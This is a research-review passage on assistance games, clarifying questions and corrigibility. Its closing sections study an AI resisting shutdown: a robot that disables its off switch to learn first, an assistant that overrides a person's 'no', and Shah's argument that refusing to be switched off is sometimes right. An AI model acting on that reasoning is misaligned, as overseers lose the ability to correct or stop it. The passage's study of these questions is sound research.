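The benchmark also tested whether a prompt could make the models more cautious. The prompt told each model to state, before each step, whether it had unresolved uncertainty about the user's preferences that it should raise. Overall scores for the GPT and Claude models changed by less than 0.03. Llama 3.1 asked so many questions that it completed only 23% of the travel tasks, down from 96%. Telling these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, to consider their uncertainty evidently didn't give them a belief that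 guided their actions.

### What developers write down

Companies also include instructions for interpreting requests in long public documents. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models to consider an instruction's wording, intention and context, and to ask for clarification when a request is unclear enough to need it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. The constitution distinguishes a user's immediate request from her deeper aim and from standards she would take for granted. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but it shouldn't build elaborate theories about what the user "really" wants.

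The documents call for much of what a good player of an assistance game would do, but they contain no probabilities or payoffs. They leave the model to judge what counts as "truly ambiguous", whereas the calculation for Maya's folder sets the threshold at 96%. That figure is only as reliable as the invented numbers behind it, and a company has no reliable way to measure how much Maya would mind losing a file.

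People can read a written norm and argue about it before anyone trains a model on it, whereas an inferred reward function may be wrong in ways that nobody notices until the assistant acts on it. But a norm still has to shape what the model does, and the failed prompt in *ACCORD* shows that an instruction alone may not be enough. Training a model to follow the norm across many examples should work better than adding a paragraph to a prompt.

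The two approaches lead to different actions when the assistant is very confident. If it is 98% sure that Maya wants the old files gone, an assistant following the calculation deletes them, while one following a norm against destroying someone's only copy without permission still checks with her first.

### Should an assistant aim at preferences at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that norms of this kind should be the target of alignment. It criticises four assumptions: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents should do so, that aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan also led the work on CLIPS, so these criticisms come from someone who has built goal inference systems and thinks they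 are useful.

For a single user, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale. People can often do this for a narrow task, such as trading price against quality when they buy groceries. They may have no settled way to trade a career against a friendship.
2. The judgments that train reward models are about narrow matters, such as how well an answer follows its instructions. They don't measure what is good for the user overall or over several years.
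3. Preferences change. Some changes happen because a person has learned something, and an assistant could then aim at what she would want if she were better informed. Other changes make her neither better nor worse informed, as when she takes up a new way of life or adapts to an oppressive one.
4. In those cases, her preferences don't determine what the assistant should do. If it serves her present preferences, it may have reason to shape her later ones. If it combines her preferences over time, someone has to decide how much each period counts.

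Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues conclude that a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, with standards that the people affected negotiate and agree on. They don't reject reward learning for narrow tasks, and they present their work as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that an assistant that sees only what users choose may serve their short-term wishes at the expense of their long-term well-being. The paper also notes that some users have no strong preferences or can't put them into words, and it treats how to balance short-term wishes against long-term well-being as an open problem.

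The most obvious reply in defense of assistance games is that a good assistant has to find out what its client wants, so the role itself requires goal inference. A norm against destroying the only copy of a file rules out some actions for Maya's assistant, but it doesn't determine whether to sort her files by date or by topic. This reply seems right, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues could accept it, since they object to treating preferences as the final target.

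The defender can also write the norm into the reward function as a very large penalty for deleting an only copy, and the assistant then behaves as the norm requires. But the designer chose that penalty because they think assistants shouldn't do such things, and didn't infer it from Maya's behaviour, so this reply gives up a good part of the original idea.

Open-universe assistance games already allow for changing preferences. Ma and colleagues start from the same psychological research, according to which people construct their preferences as they go. Their framework can represent a user who changes her mind, but it doesn't specify which changes an assistant may bring about, which is the harder part of the objection. Role norms have a similar gap, because they depend on agreement about what a good assistant does when its client's values are shifting, and people disagree about that even for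 human advisers.

### Helping without guessing the goal

The other challenge is the claim that people have goals but an assistant doesn't need to know them. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's *empowerment*, meaning her ability to affect her surroundings. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in larger environments.

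They measure how much a person's present action tells an observer about where things will end up. For each action and later state, one takes

log₂ [P(later state | current state, her action) / P(later state | current state)]

and averages it over what actually happens. Suppose Maya chooses equally often between two doors. If a fallen shelf blocks the second one, she ends up in the same room whatever she tries, the ratio is always 1, and her empowerment is 0. When a robot clears the shelf, each choice leads to a different room. The probability of the room she ends up in is now 1 given her choice and ½ without it, so her empowerment rises to 1 bit. The robot has helped her without knowing which room she prefers.

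The full objective sums this quantity over time, discounting later steps. Neural networks estimate the two probabilities from experience, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to make their ratio large.

Myers and colleagues prove that high empowerment guarantees a minimum level of reward, averaged over the person's possible goals, if she is Boltzmann-rational, those goals are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable, and the assistant looks far enough ahead. The guarantee does not cover the particular goal she has. The even spread of goals is also an assumption about what people want, though a much weaker one than a full belief over goals.

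They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, with a program that imitates human players as the partner:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In the cramped kitchen, the assistant that inferred rewards did much worse than one that moved at random, as one would expect when an assistant pursues the wrong goal in a small space. But this is only one inference method, and nobody compared empowerment with a system like CLIPS on the same task. Myers and colleagues did not test with real people. In 2025, Ellis and colleagues applied empowerment to language models, with an assistant that suggests code.

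An assistant that only maximises empowerment handles Maya's folder well at first. It sorts the files because that makes them easier to use, and it doesn't delete them because deleting an only copy removes something she could have done later. But if she then says, "Delete my old diaries for good," she wants an option gone, and the assistant has a reason to stall. Myers and colleagues give a similar example. A couple who have a child can go on fewer kinds of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having children for that reason.

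Their partial reply is that their measure counts the effects of what the person actually tends to do, so options she never uses add nothing to it. Her behaviour thus restores some information about her goals without the assistant having to name them. The measure still doesn't cover the diaries, because a decision she makes once leaves no pattern of behaviour to learn from. In that case her words are the best evidence of what she wants, and an assistant has to interpret them to use them.

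## When an assistant should ask a question

When a request can mean two things, an assistant can guess or ask. Asking usually leads to a better result, but it takes some of the user's time, and the assistant has to decide before hearing the answer whether it is worth that time. Decision theorists worked out how to make this kind of decision in the 1960s.

### What an answer is worth

For a question, the *value of information* is

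(average, over the possible answers, of the best expected reward given that answer) − (best expected reward now).

Suppose Maya types "order more coffee", and her assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting beans and 0.4 to her wanting ground coffee. The right order is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If the assistant orders beans without asking, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it always places the right order, which is worth 1. Her answer therefore adds 0.8, and the assistant should ask if the effort of reading the question and replying takes away less than that.

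Suppose she has nearly always bought beans, so the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Ordering beans is then worth 0.9, and the assistant should ask only if asking lowers the payoff by less than 0.1. With these payoffs, this limit is always twice the chance that the guess is wrong.

If asking a question caused no delay or burden, an assistant that reasons correctly would never do worse by asking, since it could always ignore the answer. The only reasons not to ask are therefore the delay or burden and possible mistakes in the assistant's reasoning.

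### Value is not the same as uncertainty

Many systems choose questions by how much uncertainty the answer would remove, which can be measured in bits. Suppose Maya is buying coffee for one of eight colleagues, all equally likely and all happy with whatever she picks. If the odds between beans and ground coffee are 60:40, asking "Beans or ground?" removes 0.97 bits. Asking "Who is it for?" removes 3 bits, so such a system would ask that instead, even though the answer could not change the order.

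The same uncertainty can also matter more in one situation than in another. In the case of Maya's folder, an assistant that asks can get 10 whether she wants the old files deleted or everything kept. Without asking, the best it can do is move the old files to a subfolder, which averages 6, so the question is worth 4. If she has a backup, the assistant is just as unsure about what she wants, but deleting the files without asking averages 7.6, so the question is worth only 2.4.

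*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of a question is exactly the uncertainty it removes if three conditions hold. The user's reward is replaced with a reward for confidence (the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the true intention), asking carries no penalty, and the assistant learns nothing from acting. An assistant that asks questions to reduce uncertainty is therefore optimising for its own confidence, which is only sometimes what the user needs.

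### When it is better to guess and be corrected

So far we have assumed that a wrong order is final. Often the user can correct it by saying "no, the other one", which considerably changes the calculation of whether to ask.

The odds are still 60:40, and asking a question lowers the payoff by 0.1. If the assistant orders beans without asking, Maya is happy six times in ten. The other four times, she corrects the order and still gets the right coffee, but the effort of correcting it lowers the payoff.

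| Situation | Ask first | Order beans and let her correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A correction costs 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| A correction costs 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A correction costs 0.1, but she misses half the mistakes | 0.90 | 0.58 |

If correcting a guess takes the user no more effort than answering a question, guessing is better, because the user has to correct only the wrong guesses but would have to answer every time. When a guess has a 60% chance of being right, asking is worthwhile only if a correction takes more than 2.5 times as much effort as an answer, and at 95% the threshold rises to 20 times.

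The last row assumes that she keeps the wrong coffee whenever she misses the mistake. Users are much more likely to miss a mistake in the thirtieth file of a program than one in their coffee. This makes guessing less attractive for agents that take many actions the user never looks at, even if each action would be easy to undo.

### Why ratings of single answers discourage questions

The coffee example shows how the effect that Laidlaw and colleagues describe could arise. If raters score each reply by what it has delivered so far, and 60% of them have beans in mind, a reply that orders beans scores 0.2 on average. A question has delivered nothing yet, so it scores 0, minus a penalty for the trouble of reading it. The guess gets the higher rating however easy the question is to read, even though the question would be worth up to 1 by the end of the conversation. Reinforcement learning on these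 ratings trains the model to guess.

A contractor with no coffee preference of her own may even give the guess full marks and never notice that the request was ambiguous.

This bias in the ratings has limits. If there were four kinds of coffee and raters were equally likely to want each one, a guess would score −0.5 on average, and the question would score higher. A company can also instruct raters to reward good questions. But the ratings then depend on which questions the raters think are good, since raters never see what the answers lead to.

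### Training models to ask

One remedy is to score a question by what happens after the user answers it, as CollabLLM does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe other training methods that do this, including *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024) and a method by Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) that models future turns of the conversation.

These methods typically treat the burden on the user as fixed. STaR-GATE and Zhang, Knox and Choi's method also assume that the conversation ends when the assistant commits to an answer, so they leave out cases where it is better for the assistant to guess and let the user correct it. A model trained this way could learn to ask too many questions in a product where users can easily fix mistakes.

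Researchers at Google trained a model to ask a whole series of questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, borrowed the idea from image generators that learn to remove noise from a picture. They started with complete profiles of people's taste in films and proceeded as follows:

1. A large model sorts the items in a profile from general to specific, for example from genres to directors, and writes a question that would reveal each one.
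2. A program removes the items from the profile one at a time, starting with the most specific, until nothing is left.
3. At each stage, a smaller model learns to produce the question that would restore the item just removed.

The trained model, a version of Gemma with 7 billion parameters, starts with an empty profile and asks a simulated user up to ten questions. It learned to ask about genre and decade early, and about humour and special effects late. Training raised the score for overlap between the reconstructed profile and the true one from 0.40 to 0.68. The model repeated itself more when it couldn't see its earlier questions along with the answers.

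But this set-up ignores which film the user ends up watching, and it has no penalty for asking questions. A question about special effects counts as a success if it fills a gap in the profile, even when every film on offer has the same effects. Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained the model to reduce uncertainty in a sensible order, which is useful for a film service that will make many recommendations from one profile but is a poor guide to whether a tenth question is worth asking.

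### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, treat each conversation as an assistance game and built an assistant called REVOIR. Unlike CLIPS, REVOIR can ask questions, and it estimates the value of each one at run time.

The user's hidden intention θ is a description in ordinary language. The shared reward is a score for how well the final result fits θ, minus costs for the messages that the user had to read and write. Nobody can solve the resulting POMDP exactly when the actions are sentences, so REVOIR approximates the solution at every turn, with no training:

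1. A language model reads the conversation and proposes several things the user might mean, five in the main question-answering tests.
2. The model scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing by the total turns the scores into a belief. Two interpretations with scores of 9 and 6, for example, get probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.
3. To estimate the value of acting, the model drafts a result and scores it against each interpretation. REVOIR averages these scores using the belief.
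4. To estimate the value of asking, the model drafts five questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each possible intention, updates the belief, drafts a new result and scores that. REVOIR averages the scores and subtracts the cost of the messages.
5. If the best question has a higher value than acting, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it acts.

When the user can correct a result, REVOIR increases the value of acting by the expected gain from a correction. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely interpretation. If two interpretations have probabilities of 60% and 40%, that chance is 0.4, the same figure as in the coffee example.

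REVOIR evaluates each question as if it will act immediately after getting the answer, so it can undervalue a question that helps only in combination with a second one.

### Ambiguous questions and fussy cooks

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", where the answer depends on which version of the film the user means. GPT-4o-mini played the user and also scored the answers from 0 to 1. In the main comparison, there was no penalty for having the user read up to 100 words or write up to 50, so REVOIR would skip a short question only if it estimated that the user's reply wouldn't help.

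The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with higher limits of 200 and 100 words for the two systems that use word limits. The ordinary agent alternates between written reasoning and actions, and decides for itself when to ask.

| System | Questions when the first answer is final | Questions when the user can correct it | Corrections | Answer score with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
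| REVOIR | 3.95 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR changed to reduce uncertainty | 5.32 | 5.66 | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary prompted agent | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Once the user could correct an answer, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions, in line with the calculation for the coffee order. The other agents asked slightly more, which may be partly due to the set-up, since an agent gets another chance to ask when its answer is rejected.

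When the first answer was final, the ordinary agent and one setting of REVOIR scored almost the same, 0.541 and 0.540. That setting asked fewer questions (3.1 versus 3.8) but used over five times as much text. REVOIR's advantage was clearer with the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, where it gave better final answers than the ordinary agents. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two methods designed to reduce uncertainty gave answers nearly as good as REVOIR's, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

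The second test had larger effects. An assistant in a simulated kitchen had to prepare dishes for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. These are the results for users whose preferences no system had seen before:

| System | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 29% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE | 34% | 2.0 |
| Ordinary prompted agent | 37% | 2.4 |
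| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned for this task | 43% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR | 50% | 2.2 |
| Always asks | 51% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences | 66% | 0 |

For users whose preferences were available in training or in the examples, REVOIR with examples satisfied 59% of preferences and Reflection-DPO satisfied 44%. REVOIR did better by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions.

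Much of REVOIR's gain seems to come from how it represents its belief about preferences, not just from its rule for when to ask. Its best version keeps a separate probability for each preference, so an answer about milk can change one and leave the rest alone. Another version keeps a probability for each complete set of preferences. It uses the same rule and asks about the same number of questions, but without examples it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than the ordinary agent. The calculation of a question's value evidently needs a good belief to be useful.

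In the kitchen, REVOIR also has to ask all its questions before it starts to cook, while the other systems could ask along the way. So it can't make the pie crust first and ask about the filling later, as the best robot in Shah and colleagues' example does.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

A model that reasons for longer does not necessarily ask more clarifying questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini as an ordinary agent at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. They found similar trends for other reasoning models. Their explanation is that the models use the extra reasoning mostly to write a better answer and little of it to decide whether to ask.

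That explanation fits the results, but the researchers inferred it from how the models behaved. It would also fit how companies train reasoning models, if the maths and programming problems they use are complete as stated and no one is there to answer questions, because a model would then gain nothing from asking.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it answered directly, with at least some reasoning, than with any interactive method, including REVOIR. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. The scoring didn't penalise length, so a long answer that covered every reading did well. Listing the possibilities is often a good alternative to asking a question when the user only wants information. It doesn't work for Maya's folder, because an assistant can't both delete the files and keep them.

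All of these results come from simulated users. The researchers also asked nine people to judge logged conversations as if they had been the user. They agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. But when the simulated user rejected an answer, they agreed in only 8 of 18 cases, which suggests that real users might have accepted many of the guesses that counted as failures. In another test, simulated users declined to answer a fifth of the questions, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR still gave the best final answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that tests with real users are an important next step.

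### Who loses when nobody asks

A company that sets one policy for all its users may find that a question isn't worth asking on average, even though it would be very valuable to some of them. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study this with a simple model in *When to Ask a Question*. One of their examples is an assistant that writes emails, where some users prefer long, polite emails and others prefer short, direct ones.

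Say that an email has ten details to settle, each with two options, and that the two types of user have opposite defaults. On each detail, a user follows her type with some probability. The assistant can ask about a detail and then guess the rest. In the model, a question costs the user as much as one correct detail is worth. The figures below are the average number of correct details minus the cost of the question:

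| Users | No questions | One question |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each type, who follow it 90% of the time | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Half of each type, who follow it 60% of the time | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 90% polite and 10% direct, who follow their type 90% of the time | 8.2 | 7.4 |

In the first case, one answer reveals a lot about the other nine details, while in the second it reveals almost nothing. In the third, the assistant does best on average by assuming that everyone is polite, and it can't improve on that by asking questions. It then gets nine out of ten details right for polite users but only one for direct users.

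The assistant might guess wrong about Maya's coffee once and right the next time, but a user with unusual tastes is worse off in every conversation, because the assistant keeps averaging over preferences she doesn't have. An assistant that remembered her between conversations could avoid this, but the model treats each user as new.

Park and colleagues also calculated how many questions an assistant should ask if the designer gives more weight to the users who do worst. They used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, counted each person's top two as liked, and set the penalty for each question at 0.3 of a correct guess. Four questions gave the best average result. With a strong aversion to inequality, the best number rose to nine, and with a stronger one, to all ten. In their theoretical model, which penalizes questions more heavily, the best number eventually falls back to zero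 as the aversion grows, because the burden of answering outweighs what the worst-off users gain.

The model assumes that the assistant knows exactly how common each type is and that answering is equally tiring for everyone. Neither is likely to be true. Still, the value of a question depends on whose reward the designer counts, and the calculation doesn't determine that choice.

### Stopping too early

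Asking well also requires finding things out step by step over a conversation. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tests this with games in which two copies of a model each have information the other lacks. In one game, one copy sees a photograph and the other has to pick it out from six.

Each player could write 128 tokens in total, divided over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. More turns should never hurt, because the players could always split the same messages into smaller pieces. More turns should help if the players ask good questions.

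The models mostly didn't do better with more turns. In the games that involved picking out pictures, every model did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when it was allowed 16, even though the prompt told players not to stop until they were completely sure. Models did improve with more turns in a game about finding a shared entry in two lists, but so did a program that proposed entries at random, and with 16 turns that program beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

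People playing a similar photograph game with each other succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, using about 60 words per game between them. The comparison with models is loose because the people spoke rather than typed, chose from more photographs and had no limit on turns. The main models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, though newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends. Because models played both sides, the results are better evidence of how models use a conversation than of how often they question a real user.

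### Habit or calculation

Some of this evidence helps distinguish an assistant that asks "beans or ground?" out of habit from one that asks because the answer would change what it orders. An experiment can test this by varying how much the answer matters while keeping the request the same.

If the shop exchanges wrong orders on the doorstep for free, an assistant that weighs how useful the answer would be stops asking, while one that asks out of habit continues. The reverse test makes a mistake expensive, for instance by changing the order to 500 bags for a hotel, and checks whether an assistant that usually guesses now asks.

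Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without user corrections is a test of this kind. The ordinary Llama agent failed it because it asked more questions when the user could correct it, although corrections made questions less valuable. Claude Haiku 4.5 practically stopped asking when the user could correct it, which is the right direction, but it had asked very few questions even without corrections.

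In programming, a computer can partly check whether the answer to a question would matter. ClarifyGPT has a model write several programs from the same instructions and asks a question when the programs behave differently. According to *CONTRA* (2026), this earlier method asks many unnecessary questions, while agents that decide for themselves often miss necessary ones. CONTRA's method looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does and filters out the rest. It achieved the best balance between missing necessary questions and asking unnecessary ones in tests with a limit of five questions, using coding agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

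The best evidence from products in daily use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

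When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to get approval before an action in 11%. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories.

Anthropic interprets Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode may also affect how often it asks. An assistant that weighs the value of answers would ask more often on complex tasks, because they leave more undecided and a wrong guess wastes more work. But a habit of asking during long tasks would produce the same increase, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

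Users seem to rely a good deal on correcting the agent after it has started. They most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Experienced users let it run without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of those interruptions probably took the place of a question that Claude Code should have asked, though others may have taken users less effort than answering a question.

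The severity of a mistake could help separate these cases. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. For most of the rest, guessing first may well be reasonable, provided someone notices the errors. An agent that accounted for the value of an answer would ask many of its questions before the irreversible actions. Researchers could check this by comparing how often it asks before reversible and irreversible steps in equally ambiguous tasks.

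## Whether uncertainty about goals makes a machine accept correction

Asking before an irreversible step achieves little if the assistant ignores the answer. *Deference* means letting a person correct, stop or overrule the machine. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason not to defer because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He hoped that making the machine uncertain about its goals would remove this reason, since a machine that doesn't know exactly what people want may serve them best by letting them stop it.

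### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this hope into a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, while the robot only has a belief about it. The robot can do one of three things:

- act at once, for example after disabling its off switch, which yields U
- propose the action and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead (U) or switches the robot off (0)
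- switch itself off (0)

Suppose U is +10 or −8 with equal probability. Acting at once yields 1 on average. If the robot waits and the person never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot therefore does best to wait and leave its off switch enabled.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the person allows the action exactly when it is good for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

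- P(U > 0) × the average gain when U is positive
- P(U < 0) × the average loss when U is negative

Here these are 5 and 4, so waiting is better by 4. The reasoning is the same as for the question about coffee beans, with the switch in place of a spoken answer. The reasoning holds only if the robot treats the switch as evidence about U. If the robot believed the switch was triggered at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

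People do make mistakes, however. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

0.5 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 8 × e = 5 − 9e,

which is more than 1 as long as e is below 4/9, or about 0.44. A person who is only slightly better than a coin toss is still worth consulting. But this changes quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a faultless person | Waiting is best while e is below |
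|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 6.40 | 8.00 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 9.10 | 9.50 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.008 |

Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its action is good and thinks the person errs 5% of the time. If she says no, it is equally likely that she has wrongly stopped a good action and that she has rightly stopped a bad one. With equal chances of +10 and −8, going ahead is still worth 1 on average, so a robot that can go ahead after hearing "no" will do so. This calculation uses the error rate that the robot assumes, which may be higher than the real one.

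Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this trade-off themselves. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also work out the case of a Boltzmann-rational person and a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

σ² × (how steeply her chance of approving rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

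The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the human's decisions were unrelated to U. The robot has more reason to wait when its belief about U spans a wide range, and less when it strongly expects U to be positive or negative.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot produces less value for the person if it is less sure of the person's goals than its evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A designer who keeps the robot very unsure so that it will accept correction may therefore make it less useful.

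### Which mistakes matter

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, thinks the error rates in the lower rows of such a table are realistic. In his example, an assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a faultless Alice is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking when ε is above about 1.2%.

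The limit is so low partly because Neth assumes that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a wonderful hotel as about a mediocre one. If she is instead Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, she answers wrongly about 1.4% of the time overall, which is above Neth's limit. But nearly all of her mistakes concern hotels she barely likes or barely dislikes, so deferring is worth about 40.48 and Rob still defers.

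Which assumption is better depends on why people give wrong answers. Careless mistakes probably become rarer as the stakes rise. Neth considers people who lie strategically or deceive themselves about what they want, and high stakes may encourage both. People can also approve a plan because it is too complicated to follow, and the most consequential plans are often complicated.

Neth also distinguishes between hearing Alice's answer and deferring to it, a distinction missing from the original argument. Rob always has a reason to hear her answer, since he can ignore it, but deferring means giving up that choice. If ε is 2%, a "no" makes it about 84% likely that Alice would dislike the hotel. Booking is still worth 2.8 on average, because she could gain far more than she could lose. So Rob listens and then books the hotel anyway, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

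Even the incentive to listen depends on how the machine makes decisions. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may reasonably avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also intractable in general, so a realistic machine should allow for the chance that it will update incorrectly. These points matter more for proving that a machine will listen than for building one, since an engineer might accept a machine that nearly always listens. Neth replies that a single failure to defer could be irreversible.

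His most damaging point is that the off switch may not protect people from a badly specified objective, which was its purpose. Once people can make mistakes, whether the machine uses the switch as intended depends on its prior belief about what they want, and a designer may find that belief no easier to specify than the objective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) shows that for any belief and any pattern of human error, the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. This simplifies the analysis, but someone still has to get those statistics right.

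### A machine that has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the incentive to defer is temporary even when nobody makes mistakes. His argument, set out in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, goes roughly like this:

1. A machine is unsure which of several goals is the right one, and it believes that people know.
2. Letting people switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves may then be better than acting on its current guess.
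3. But it has another option, which is to stay on, learn everything it can about the goal by observing people, and then pursue the goal itself.
4. If the machine is much more capable than people are, this option is better than letting them switch it off.
5. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off now, while it is still uncertain.

In the small game, a robot that is uncertain about its goal can still do better by disabling the switch. Suppose U is again +10 or −8 with equal probability, and the robot expects the person to make the wrong decision at the switch 10% of the time. It could instead disable the switch and watch her for a month, after which it would misjudge the action only 5% of the time. Waiting for her decision yields an expected 4.1, while disabling the switch and learning first yields 4.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the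 switch is the robot's only source of information in their model, and that a robot with other sources might do better to disable it, learn, and then decide.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. People try to stop it, pointing out that it hasn't yet learned the colour. It asks them, they answer "red", and it makes red paperclips. Their answer removes all the machine's uncertainty but doesn't correct its mistake, because it was never uncertain about whether to make paperclips.

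Astral Codex Ten printed several replies from Russell, along with Yudkowsky's answers. Russell argued that a machine that starts with a weak prior and converges gradually would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. He also argued that having a method for discovering human values is real progress, just as a proven algorithm for square roots is better than guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argued that a rule about humans doesn't help if it leads to the wrong goal, because the machine will still do best by its own standards if it extracts what it needs from people and carries on.

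Russell and Yudkowsky seem to be describing different machines. If the prior includes what people really want and the model of human behavior is sound, Russell's machine gradually learns what they want, and it loses its reason to defer only as it stops needing correction. Yudkowsky's objection applies when the prior or the model is wrong, because learning more then makes the machine confidently wrong about what people want.

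Some machines may also never finish learning what a person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that observing a person who acts as if alone can leave a machine unsure which of two goals the person has, when every best action for one is also a best action for the other. Suppose Maya is equally likely to insist on her red mug or to be happy with either the red or the blue one. If she takes the red mug, the probability that she insists on it rises only to two thirds, even if she makes no mistakes. Watching her on many more mornings would settle the question, but some decisions arise only once, and a machine facing one of these can still learn something from a correction.

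### When refusing is right

Shah accepts that a well-informed assistant would sometimes refuse to let people switch it off, and he doesn't consider this a flaw. Parents who care about their toddler don't go along with it when the toddler angrily wishes them dead. In his view, people distrust machines with fixed objectives because they expect the objective to be wrong, but an assistant would take great care to get it right. If it expected to act for billions of years, it would be worth spending a thousand of them to learn a single fact about human preferences, if that fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that followed.

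This reply applies only to an assistant with the right model of the human and the right set of possible goals, and Shah says nobody knows how to specify either. He concedes that the missing off switch narrows the safety margins of assistance games, since an assistant that sometimes refuses correction may refuse when people try to fix an error in its set-up.

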